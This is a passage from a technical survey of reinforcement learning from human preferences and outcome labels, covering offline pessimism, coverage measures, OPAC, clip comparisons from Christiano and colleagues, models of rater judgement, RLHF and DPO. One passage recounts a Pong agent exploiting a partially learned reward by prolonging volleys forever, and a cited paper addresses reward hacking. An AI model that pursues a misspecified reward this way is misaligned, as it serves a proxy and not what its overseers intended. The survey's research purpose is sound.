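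In *Human-in-the-loop*, the functions take a pair of trajectories and predict which one a rater will prefer. The algorithm chooses pairs of policies as Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm does, but it measures the uncertainty of a pair by the largest disagreement between functions that fit the past comparisons. Preferences may depend on the whole history and need not come from scores, as long as some policy wins at least half the time against every other. A nearly identical algorithm handles good/bad labels without assuming a logistic curve.

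When preferences are linear in d_T known features and transitions are linear in d_P known features, the algorithm's regret is of order (d_P√H + d_T)√K, within a factor of √H of the lower bound. But the algorithm is computationally inefficient because it searches over history-dependent policies.

If a curve converts a linear score into a probability, the bound on the eluder dimension grows to about d · r², where r is the ratio of the curve's largest slope to its smallest. For the logistic function and score differences of up to 5, r is about 38, so r² is about 1,400. A curve with a flat section, such as a ReLU, has no finite r, so this bound does not apply. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* that with a ReLU the eluder dimension itself can be exponentially larger than the number of features.

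The hidden-direction problem shows what this condition excludes. The slope of the reward is always between 1/3 and 2/3 at step 1 and always −1/3 at step 2, but the sum of the two rewards is flat until x reaches 2/3. The eluder dimension is therefore small for each step but exponential for whole trajectories.

A large eluder dimension doesn't always make a problem hard. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that a single ReLU has an exponential eluder dimension, but that a different algorithm can do better for that class. The lower bound for the hidden direction applies to every algorithm, so no such improvement is possible there.

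Linear rewards avoid the problem because a sum of linear functions is still linear, and they also make computation easier. For linear Markov decision processes with unknown transitions, Liu and colleagues combine noisy reward weights with bonuses for uncertain transitions, much as UCBVI-TS does for tabular problems. When each step's reward lies between −1 and 1, the regret is of order d^(5/2)H²√K, even when only the total reward for each trajectory is observed. The algorithm runs efficiently, but it must be given features in which both the rewards and the transitions are linear.

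## Learning from a fixed set of labelled trajectories

All the algorithms so far choose what to try next. Sometimes that is too dangerous or expensive, and the learner has only K trajectories recorded earlier, each with a label. Researchers call learning from such recordings offline reinforcement learning. The recordings come from some existing policy, such as a hospital's usual treatment. We call this the data policy.

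Optimism is a poor rule for learning from a fixed set of trajectories. UCBVI can try an action whose value it may be overestimating, because it can use data from later episodes to correct the mistake. An offline learner can't correct its mistakes this way because it collects no new episodes.

### Penalties instead of bonuses

The usual remedy is pessimism, which subtracts the uncertainty from an estimate instead of adding it. Here is the planning pass for the valley problem again, using the same 40 episodes but with the bonuses subtracted as penalties and negative values set to 0.

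| Step | Valley, stay | Valley, climb | Hill, rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 0 + 0 − 0.5, raised to 0 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0 + 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.5, raised to 0 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0 + 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.5, raised to 0 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |

The learner stays in the valley. If a climb really succeeds 40% of the time, it loses 0.08 per episode by staying, as the learner without bonuses did, and 16 recorded climbs are too few to reveal the mistake.

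What pessimism offers in return is a guarantee. Write V_low(π) for the pessimistic value of a policy and π̂ for the policy where it is highest. If the penalties are at least as large as the errors, V_low never exceeds the true value V, and

V(π̂) ≥ V_low(π̂) ≥ V_low(π*).

The loss V(π*) − V(π̂) is therefore at most V(π*) − V_low(π*), the amount by which the learner underrates the best policy. This bound involves only the best policy, which does not appear in the corresponding bound for UCBVI, so the data must cover what a good policy does but need not cover bad ones. A learner without penalties needs data about every policy it might choose, because a few poorly tested policies will look excellent by luck.

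### A reward model that fits the data and chooses badly

The same problem arises when a learner fits a reward model to human comparisons and then picks whatever scores highest. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that this method can fail even with a single decision and any amount of data.

Their proof uses four actions. In a version with concrete numbers, two unknown weights v and w determine all the scores:

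| Action | Score | True value if v = −1 and w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | v + w | −0.9 |
| 2 | v | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | w | 0.1 |

The data contain thousands of comparisons between actions 1 and 2, which reveal w. The only evidence about v is a single comparison between actions 2 and 3. Action 2 is worse than action 3 but has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the best-fitting v is positive, so the learner picks action 1 or 2 and loses at least 1. Adding more comparisons of actions 1 and 2 doesn't bring the expected loss below 0.1.

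A pessimistic learner that measures scores relative to action 3 puts a large penalty on actions 1 and 2, because both depend on v. Action 4 depends only on w and gets almost no penalty, even though no rater compared it with anything. The pessimistic learner's loss shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate.

### Coverage of steps and coverage of trajectories

Offline guarantees depend on how often the data policy did what a good policy π would do. There are two ways to measure this:

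C_step = the largest ratio P_π(s, a at step h) / P_data(s, a at step h), over all steps, states and actions

C_traj = the largest ratio P_π(τ) / P_data(τ), over all trajectories.

In the three-step example, suppose the data policy flips a coin at every step. The best policy always plays RLR. It takes each of its actions with probability 1, and the data policy takes the same action with probability 1/2, so C_step is 2. The data policy produces the whole sequence RLR with probability 1/8, so C_traj is 8. With thirty steps, C_step is still 2, but C_traj is about a billion.

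If the data include a reward at every step, the relevant measure is C_step, because the learner can estimate the reward of a state–action pair from every trajectory that passes through it. If the data include only each trajectory's total reward, C_traj seems the natural measure. A reward model fitted to totals accurately predicts the totals of trajectories like the recorded ones, but its errors at single steps might cancel on those trajectories and add up on a trajectory that the data policy almost never produced.

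### From step coverage to trajectory error

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that good step coverage is enough. In their method, the learner fits step rewards to half of the recorded totals by least squares, uses them to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and passes the result to any offline algorithm designed for per-step rewards.

The proof depends on what they call the change of trajectory measure lemma. Let f(s, a) be the error in a fitted step reward and f(τ) the sum of these errors along a trajectory. Up to a constant,

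average of |f(τ)| under π ≤ √( H³ · C_step · average of f(τ)² under the data policy ).

The left side is the error on a new policy's trajectories, and the right side contains only step coverage and the error on trajectories like the recorded ones.

The three-step example shows why this can be true. The earlier least-squares estimates were too low at step 2 and too high at step 3 by the same amount, so the errors cancel on every trajectory, including ones the learner has never seen. If the error depended on the action at step 1, later errors could not reliably cancel it, because under a Markov data policy what happens at steps 2 and 3 doesn't depend on that action. The fitted totals would then be wrong on some of the recorded trajectories.

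More generally, if the totals fit well, the error accumulated on the way to a state must be nearly the same for every common route to it. A new policy can then combine routes in new ways without adding much error. This may fail at some states, but the data policy rarely visits them, and π visits them at most C_step times as often. The proof adds up these risks over the H steps, whereas a bound based on C_traj would multiply the ratios.

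If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fitted rewards give the value of any policy to within about H^(3/2) √(C_step / K), leaving out constants and the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. The simple method needs good coverage of every policy it might return, because it fixes one reward model in advance. A pessimistic version needs good coverage only of the best policy. It keeps every model of the rewards and transitions that fits the data well, and chooses the policy whose lowest value under these models is highest.

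Jia and colleagues conclude that if step labels work better in practice, the reason is probably the algorithms and not a lack of information in the totals. Two things weaken this conclusion. First, a polynomial factor in H can still mean a lot of data. By their comparison, when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the pessimistic version needs H³ times as many trajectories as its counterpart with per-step rewards, a factor of 8,000 for 20 steps. Second, the theorem offers little for token-by-token language models, which are part of its motivation. Their state is the whole text so far, so reaching the last state already means producing nearly the whole trajectory, and C_step is essentially the same as C_traj. The guarantee for step labels is equally weak in that case because it also depends on C_step.

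### Advantages as step rewards

Some practical methods create step labels from outcomes. After a step, they run a fixed policy many times from that point and score the step by the average final result. That average estimates Q(s, a), the expected reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Subtracting V(s), the policy's expected reward from s before it picks an action, gives the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

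Jia and colleagues show that Q can be a bad step reward and that A is a correct one. In their example, the learner first chooses room b or room c, which earns nothing. The two actions available next earn 1 and 0 in room b, and 2/3 and 1/2 in room c. The policy being scored goes to room b and would take the worse action in either room, so Q is 0 for choosing b and 1/2 for choosing c. The table shows what the learner collects if it then takes the better action.

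| First choice | True total | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Room c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Adding up Q-values counts future rewards twice. The 1/2 for choosing room c already includes what the policy would earn there, and the 2/3 then counts the same step again. A learner that maximises this sum goes to room c and loses 1/3.

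With deterministic transitions, the advantage equals r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s). Adding these along a trajectory cancels every V except the one at the start, which is the same for all trajectories, so the sum of advantages is the total reward minus a constant. With random transitions this holds on average, so the best policy is the same even if the advantages come from a poor policy.

This result lies somewhat outside the offline setting because the theorem assumes that the learner knows the transitions, and estimating advantages requires new runs from chosen states. Such runs are easy to generate from an unfinished text but impossible to generate from a patient's condition last year.

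### OPAC and the price of a single label

Ren and Xie work out more precisely how much harder it is to learn from total rewards than from per-step rewards. Their algorithm, OPAC (outcome-based pessimistic actor–critic), fits rewards and values together, as Chen and colleagues' joint objective did for online learning, but uses pessimism instead of optimism.

OPAC starts with a policy π that picks actions at random. In each round, the learner

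1. chooses a value function f and a reward function R that minimise

   (advantage of π over the recorded actions, according to f) + β · (Bellman loss of f and R) + β · (label loss of R);

2. multiplies the probability of each action a in state s by exp(f(s, a)/η) and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

The first term averages f over the actions π would take in each recorded state, subtracts f for the recorded action, and adds up the differences over the steps. Minimising it gives π the lowest estimated value, relative to the recorded actions, that fits the data. The two losses keep f and R close to the recorded data, and β sets how closely. In step 2, η controls how fast the policy changes. After the final round, the learner runs each episode with a policy picked at random from all the rounds.

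When each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, OPAC comes within ε of the best policy after about H⁴ · C_step / ε² trajectories, where C_step refers only to the best policy. This assumes, among other things, that the candidate functions satisfy a form of Bellman completeness. Ren and Xie prove a lower bound of order H⁴/ε² for problems where C_step is at most 2. They cite a lower bound of H³/ε² for per-step rewards and conclude that learning from a single label per trajectory requires H times as many trajectories, or 20 times as many when there are 20 steps.

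The hard problem is a longer version of the three-step example. At each of H steps, one action is slightly better, and the recordings contain random actions. The label is H with probability (total/H) and 0 otherwise, so it is correct on average but extremely noisy. This noise accounts for much of the learner's loss in reward. In a rough calculation, noise of size x in the label leaves an error of about x/√K in the estimated difference between the two actions at each step. Errors of that size at H steps reduce the learner's total reward by about Hx/√K.

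| Feedback in this problem | Noise | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| A separate noisy reward at every step | about 1 | H²/ε² |
| The sum of those rewards | about √H | H³/ε² |
| One label of 0 or H | about H | H⁴/ε² |

How much a single label per trajectory slows learning therefore depends on how the label's errors arise, as in online learning with totals. The published figures of H³ and H⁴ also come from different hard problems than this one, which has deterministic transitions.

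The upper and lower bounds match only if one ignores logarithms, including the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. The hard problem has 2^H candidates, so that logarithm is about 0.7H. The constant in the lower bound is about one in a million, so the result shows how the number of trajectories needed grows with the horizon but is not a practical guide to how many to collect.

### When every step must succeed

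All of this assumes that the label is a sum plus noise. Ren and Xie prove that the results are very different if a run is labelled a success only when every step succeeds. Suppose the correct actions in the three-step example are R, L and R, and the label is 1 only for a run with no mistakes.

| Trajectories | Correct steps | Label |
|---|---|---|
| RLR | 3 | 1 |
| LLR, RRR, RLL | 2 | 0 |
| LLL, RRL, LRR | 1 | 0 |
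| LRL | 0 | 0 |

The label for LLR is 0, the same as for LRL, and it rules out only LLR itself. A count of correct steps would show that two of LLR's three actions are correct. If the data consist of eight random trajectories, there is a 34% chance that none of them is the correct sequence, RLR, and the learner must then guess among the sequences it has not seen. If each step were marked good or bad, one recorded trajectory would reveal all three correct actions.

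Ren and Xie prove that any learner with at most 2^(H−2) random trajectories has an expected loss of at least 1/8 on some H-step problem of this kind, where the best policy always succeeds. For 30 steps, that limit is about 270 million trajectories. C_step is 2 throughout, so step coverage no longer prevents this loss.

The difficulty comes from the random data policy as much as from the label. If the recordings came from someone who takes the correct action with 90% probability at each step, about 4% of thirty-step runs, or one in 24, would succeed. Because the problem is deterministic, the learner could then simply copy a successful run.

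### What makes other labels learnable

Ren and Xie use two numbers to mark out the rules for combining step rewards that a learner can handle.

The reward-process coefficient, κ, measures how well step rewards can be inferred from labels. It is unrelated to the curvature constant of the logistic function, which is also written κ. For two candidate sets of step rewards, the squared differences between their rewards, summed over steps, are divided by the squared difference between their labels, with both quantities averaged over the data. The coefficient is the largest such ratio. In the three-step example, RLR could be correct under one candidate and LRL under the other. These candidates differ at all three steps, but their labels differ on only two of the eight trajectories, so the ratio is 3/(2/8) = 12. For thirty steps it is about 16 billion.

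The Bellman inverse coefficient measures how much planning backwards shrinks the same differences. When every step must succeed, an action's value is its own success (0 or 1) times the chance that all later steps succeed. If that chance is 1/4, being wrong about whether the action succeeds changes its value by only 1/4. When step rewards are summed instead, the same error changes the value by the full amount, and the coefficient is 1.

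If neither coefficient grows exponentially with H, a general version of OPAC needs only a polynomial number of trajectories. The learner must know the combining rule, which must also allow backward planning and satisfy some smoothness conditions. The rule for a game that ends at the first reward of zero or less doesn't satisfy them. In that game, a run with rewards 1, 1 and −1 gets the same total as ten steps of 0.1 each, so the label may not show that a run ended early.

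A large reward-process coefficient suggests that learning may be difficult, but does not prove it impossible. When each label is an ordinary sum of step rewards, the coefficient can be infinite, because the sums may not determine the individual rewards. Learning is still possible in this case, and Ren and Xie treat it with a separate argument.

### Offline learning from comparisons

Replacing the squared label loss with the logistic loss is the only change OPAC needs to learn from comparisons. The leading term keeps its dependence on H and C_step but gains an extra factor because the logistic curve is flat at its ends. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the number of comparisons grows by a factor of about 2κ, where the curvature constant κ is roughly e^R for totals between 0 and R.

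Jia and colleagues prove a similar result with a worse factor, e^(4R). Their result also covers direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a policy to fit comparisons without a separate reward model. They regard exponential growth with R as a basic property of the Bradley–Terry model. The online method avoids this growth by repeatedly replacing the opponent with a better one, but an offline learner cannot choose new opponents.

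Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, aim for an algorithm that people can run. Their method, model-based conservative planning (MCP), first finds the reward function and transition model that best fit the data. It then repeats two steps:

1. It looks for rewards and transitions that make the current policy look as bad as possible relative to reference trajectories, with penalties for disagreeing with the best-fitting models on the recorded data.
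2. It shifts the policy towards actions that do well under these unfavourable models.

Earlier methods with similar guarantees searched over all plausible models, which is hard to do with neural networks, whereas penalties are easier to compute.

The number of comparisons in MCP's guarantee grows like 1/ε². The guarantee also depends on how well the data cover the policies the algorithm passes through during training, which nobody can check in advance. Wang and Zhou nevertheless describe the guarantee as requiring data only about one good policy. Its coverage measure for rewards compares whole trajectories, and the general limit they give for that measure is C_traj.

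MCP was tested on eight simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with three runs per task. The table compares it with APPO, another offline method with a theoretical guarantee, and MR, which fits an ordinary reward model. The last row gives results for an offline algorithm trained on the true rewards.

| Method | Mean success, 500 comparisons | Mean success, 1,000 comparisons | Average rank |
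|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 49% | 54% | 2.25 |
| APPO | 54% | 56% | 2.81 |
| MR | 49% | 51% | 2.88 |
| True rewards | 86% | 86% | – |

Wang and Zhou say that MCP has the best mean performance, which is true of its average rank but not of its success rate. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With 1,000 comparisons, MCP succeeded 63% of the time at pressing a button, compared with 8% for MR, but only 21% of the time at sweeping, compared with 88% for MR.

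Wang and Zhou's test of MCP's separate parts is better evidence for pessimism. On a lever-pulling task, the full method quickly reached a high success rate, but the learner made little progress when they removed the penalty on either the rewards or the transitions.

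## Human comparisons of short clips in games and simulated robots

In 2017, before most of the theory in the earlier sections existed, Christiano and colleagues used pairwise comparisons to train deep neural networks. They proved no regret bound, but they taught a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. Others later used the same method to train language models.

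### How the method works

Three processes run at the same time:

1. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise the rewards that a neural network predicts for each step.
2. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent and picks the better clip in each pair, or marks a tie.
3. The reward network learns to predict these answers. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, with the sum of a clip's predicted step rewards as its score.

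The clips last one to two seconds, which is 15 to 60 steps for the robots and 25 steps for the Atari games. People needed three to five seconds per comparison. In an Atari run, 5,500 comparisons cover at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps, or about half a percent.

To choose the pairs, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks, each on a different random sample of the answers. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those for which the networks' predictions of the preferred clip differed most. The agent's reward was the average of the three rescaled predictions.

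### What the agents learned

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Mixed |
| Repeated backflips | 900 | Learned |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Staying level with other cars in a racing game | 1,300 | Mostly learned |

The last three behaviours have no standard reward function, so the researchers could judge them only by watching.

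Christiano and colleagues also replaced the person with a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward. On most robot tasks, a human answer was 50 to 100% as useful as one from the program. Agents trained with 1,400 of the program's answers did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. They suggest this may be because the learned reward also credited behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward.

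The Atari games were harder. With the program's answers, agents nearly matched ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong but never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout. With human answers, the agent failed to clear the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human answers worked better than the true reward. An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns any reward, but people gave it credit for getting closer.

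Each result with human answers comes from a single run, and the researchers themselves gave the answers for two of the robot tasks and all three new behaviours. The experiments show that the method can work, but they are too limited to establish small differences between tasks.

Experiments that removed parts of the method showed that choosing pairs by disagreement was worse than choosing them at random on some tasks. Comparing single frames instead of clips would have required many more answers. Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training did the most damage. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same volley went on forever. The reward network had learned only part of the goal, and the agent then moved into situations where the missing part mattered.

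### What is missing for a regret bound

Clips are short segments of a trajectory, and keeping them short helps keep the answers informative. The three networks are used like a confidence set, which is the set of rewards that still fit the data. Wu and Sun's later rule for requesting labels also checks whether plausible rewards disagree about a pair. But a confidence set contains the true reward with a known probability, while three networks trained on overlapping data may all make the same mistake.

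The larger difference is that disagreement affects only which clips a person sees, not where the agent goes. The agent maximises the average prediction plus a small entropy bonus for acting unpredictably. That bonus is just as large in familiar situations as in new ones, so it would not lead the agent through the combination lock, and no proof can bound how long the agent takes to find a good policy.

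A rater who knows the lock's code can make up for some of this by preferring clips with correct moves. Those preferences would help the agent as the clicks did in Kausik and colleagues' version of the lock. Whether this works depends on what people mean when they prefer one clip to another.

### Reward in the clip, or good decisions?

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare the total reward within each clip, known as the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far the behaviour was from optimal. They measure this by the clip's regret,

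regret(clip) = Σ [ V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ],

where the sum runs over the steps in the clip, and V* and Q* are the values under the best policy, as before. Over a whole episode, this adds up on average to the loss V* − V_k in the earlier regret bounds.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because each step away wastes one step and requires another to undo it. The regret model gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred.

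The two models can also predict opposite preferences. In the three-step example, playing R earns 0.5 at step 2 and 0.3 at step 3, so the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the step-2 clip 55% of the time. But R is worse than L by 0.4 at step 2 and is the best action at step 3, so the regret model predicts that people will prefer the step-3 clip 60% of the time.

This problem comes from cutting trajectories into clips. If transitions are deterministic and two complete trajectories start in the same state, the regret of each is V* minus its total reward, so both models predict the same answers.

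To see which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught 50 online workers the rewards of a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid and collected 1,812 comparisons of clips. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer that people chose. The gap between the models is small, but the regret model produced a nearly optimal policy more often from sets of about 18 to 90 comparisons. With 180 or more, both models always did. These results come from a single game without randomness, whose rewards people had learned beforehand.

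Another weakness of partial return is that adding the same number to every step's reward changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but can change the best policy if the agent's actions affect when the episode ends. For example, if the reward for each step before reaching a goal changes from −1 to +1, the best policy is never to arrive. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem because they had removed early endings from their tasks. They had done so because ending an episode when the robot falls over would give the agent information about the goal that no person had provided.

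### Why the wrong model can still work

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains how a method that assumes partial return could have done so well if people judge by regret. In that case, the reward network learns the advantage under the best policy, which is each step's regret with the sign reversed. In the three-step example, the best action at each step gets 0, and the other actions get −0.5, −0.4 and −0.2. Maximising the sum still gives the best trajectory, RLR, as it does with the advantages that Jia and colleagues used as step rewards.

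This advantage is easier to learn from than the true reward, because the number for each step already shows which action is best. This could help explain the result on Enduro. It can't explain why training on the program's answers worked better than training on the true reward in the robot tasks, since the program compared partial returns.

The argument is exact only if the network learns the advantage without error. If errors make the predicted rewards around a loop sum to more than zero, the agent may keep circling instead of finishing the task.

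### What raters expect from the agent

The regret model assumes that a rater imagines perfect behaviour after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if a rater prefers it and the trained car drives imperfectly, the car may go over the edge.

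They therefore replace the optimal policy in the regret formula with the policy the rater believes the agent will follow. In their human study, people's preferences changed when their beliefs about the agent's abilities were changed. In simulations, training often worked worse when raters assumed a perfect agent than when their beliefs matched what the agent could learn to do.

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) combines the two ideas. In its model, a clip's score is the reward collected before the last step, plus the value of continuing from that step under the policy the rater is watching. The rater then has to guess only how this agent will continue, and the guess matters less for longer clips because the model discounts later rewards. But longer clips also make the algorithm's updates noisier. It adjusts the policy without a reward network, by multiplying together one probability ratio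 for every step in a clip. In tests on simulated robots and a language model, performance suffered when clips were too short or too long.

Another option is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained people to judge by either partial return or regret, and their answers moved towards the model they were taught. When they then judged a different game, only the partial-return training still had an effect, probably because working out regret was too tiring. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which should also push answers towards partial return.

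Researchers who simulate human answers also have to choose a model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses comparisons of whole trajectories because partial-return labels on clips don't match human judgements. Comparing whole trajectories makes credit assignment harder.

### How many rewards fit the same answers

Even with the right model, many reward functions can fit the same comparisons. *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) calls a reward compatible if it predicts a person's preference for every pair of trajectories. The paper assumes that people compare summed rewards over whole trajectories, so its results don't settle the dispute about clips.

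If the rater never makes mistakes, the learner must in the worst case rank all SA state–action pairs separately at each step. It needs at least HSA(SA − 1)/2 comparisons if it chooses them all in advance, and on the order of HSA log₂(SA) if it can use earlier answers to choose the next one. For 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, these are 15,600 and, ignoring constant factors, about 4,300. With fewer comparisons, the error in the recovered reward can be arbitrarily large.

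Training the simulated robots took only 700 comparisons, although they have infinitely many possible states. The reward networks could generalise between similar states, and they had to predict reward well only in the states the agent visited. But the learned reward may be wrong in other states, as happened in Pong, where it led to endless volleys.

### Planning with uncertainty in 2026

Recent work on control tries to learn more from each human label. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) learns a shared description of states from many users' trajectories, because each user gives only a few noisy labels. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), people compare clips generated by a learned model of the environment and can add safety reasons for their choices.

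Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, add the exploration that the 2017 method lacked. Their agent trains several networks each to predict rewards, transitions and long-term values. At every step, it imagines hundreds of action sequences, usually seven steps long, and looks for the one with the highest total of

- the predicted rewards, plus bonuses for disagreement about rewards and transitions;
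- the predicted value after the last step, plus a bonus for disagreement about that value.

The agent takes the first action and plans again. This is close to UCBVI, but it uses disagreement between networks in place of visit counts. Once the agent has used up its comparisons, it switches to a learned policy without bonuses.

On ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, average success over the whole of training was 76.1%. Two earlier methods without a transition model reached 60.8% and 61.6%. Because the averages include early training, they measure how fast an agent learns as well as how good it becomes. Removing parts of UBP2 gave these results:

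| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% |
| No reward bonus | 75.5% |
| No value bonus | 74.3% |
| No transition bonus | 69.8% |
| No special rule for choosing pairs | 69.3% |
| None of these | 62.6% |

The transition bonus matters more than the reward bonus, as it does in UCBVI. The smallest differences in the table mean little, though, because results varied widely between runs on the harder tasks.

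The rule for choosing pairs adds the predicted chance that the first clip wins to the networks' disagreement about that chance. Oddly, this can favour pairs whose answer is almost certain in advance. A pair with a 98% prediction and almost no disagreement scores higher than an even pair with a disagreement of 0.3. On difficult tasks the rule still worked better than choosing pairs by disagreement alone, possibly because it concentrates questions on successful behaviour.

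Nabail and colleagues also prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes if errors in the estimated values do too. Their proof assumes reliable uncertainty estimates and perfect planning, and they don't calculate how many comparisons the reward model needs. In the experiments, the limit on comparisons ranged from 500 for closing a door to 10,000 for using a hammer, where average success was still only 30%. When the agent had to use camera images to learn to run, the methods without a transition model did better.

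A program gave all the answers by comparing true rewards. It is still unknown how well UBP2 would learn from people who judge a clip by its decisions or by what they expect to happen next.

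## Language models trained on comparisons of whole answers

The method used to train simulated robots from short clips also works for text. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training then makes answers like it more likely. Both answers are complete trajectories that start from the same prompt, so how people judge a clip that stops halfway doesn't matter.

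### Text as an episode

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes this as a Markov decision process:

- The state is the prompt plus every token written so far.
- The action is the next token.
- The next state is the old state with the new token added, so transitions are deterministic and known in advance.
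- The episode ends when the model writes an end marker. Only that last action earns a reward, which is the score of the whole answer.

The policy is the model, since it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Because the state contains the whole history, any score for an answer is Markovian, even if it depends on the order of the words. But including the history makes the number of states enormous. If L and R in the three-step example were tokens, there would be seven states instead of three. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens.

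Many papers therefore ignore the steps and treat the whole answer as one action. The model receives a prompt x, produces an answer y and gets a score r(x, y), which makes the problem a one-step bandit. *CPGD* (2025) describes both the step-by-step and one-step versions as widely used. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* notes that they are statistically equivalent, because the transitions are known and deterministic.

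However, the one-step view provides no feedback on single tokens, as *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out. It also makes no use of the beginnings that many answers share. If the starting model gives each correct token a probability of 1/2, writing a correct 30-token answer by chance is as hard as opening the thirty-step combination lock, even though the model finds each correct token within a few tries. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* proves that exploring token by token can exploit these shared beginnings, but only under extra assumptions about the value function.

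### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) is the best-known early example of training a language model to follow instructions in this way. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, divide the standard procedure into four stages:

1. A pre-trained model learns from example answers. The result is the starting model, π_ref.
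2. The starting model writes two answers to each prompt, and a person picks the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It uses the Bradley–Terry model and minimises −Σ log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the other one.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO, trains the language model π to maximise the average of

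r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

The second term penalizes moving away from the starting model, because the reward model learned from that model's answers and may be badly wrong about very different ones. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 100 times as likely as before, the penalty for that answer is 0.46. The penalty does a similar job to the pessimism of offline algorithms, but it measures only how far the model has moved, not how uncertain the reward model is about the new answers.

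The reward model gives one score per answer, while PPO updates the probability of every token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, explain how the two fit together. Each token carries its own share of the penalty, and the last token also receives the score. A value network then predicts, from each unfinished answer, what the final score will be. Leaving out the penalty, a token's credit is the change it makes to this prediction:

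| | Predicted or final score | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1.0 | – |
| After token 1 | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| After token 2 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| After token 3, the end | 1.2 | +0.3 |

The credits add up to 0.2, the amount by which the answer's score exceeded the first prediction. PPO makes tokens with positive credit more likely and the others less likely. No label marks token 2 as a mistake. The value network has to infer this from the final scores of many other answers, so errors in its predictions cause errors in the credits.

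### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, does without the reward model and the reinforcement learning stage. It relies on the fact that the objective in stage 4 has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and β is 0.5:

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Best new probability | β log(new / starting) |
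|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.305 | −0.247 |
| B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.244 | −0.247 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.451 | 0.753 |

The last column equals the reward minus 0.247. Anyone who knows the two sets of probabilities can therefore recover the rewards up to a constant, and a comparison never depends on that constant. DPO puts the last column in place of the rewards in the Bradley–Terry model and trains the language model directly, by minimising

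−Σ log σ( β log( π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x) ) − β log( π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x) ) ).

This looks like a method for one-step bandits, but it also defines a score for every token. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the implied reward is a sum too. Rafailov and colleagues show that, for the best policy, each token's part is

β log( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s),

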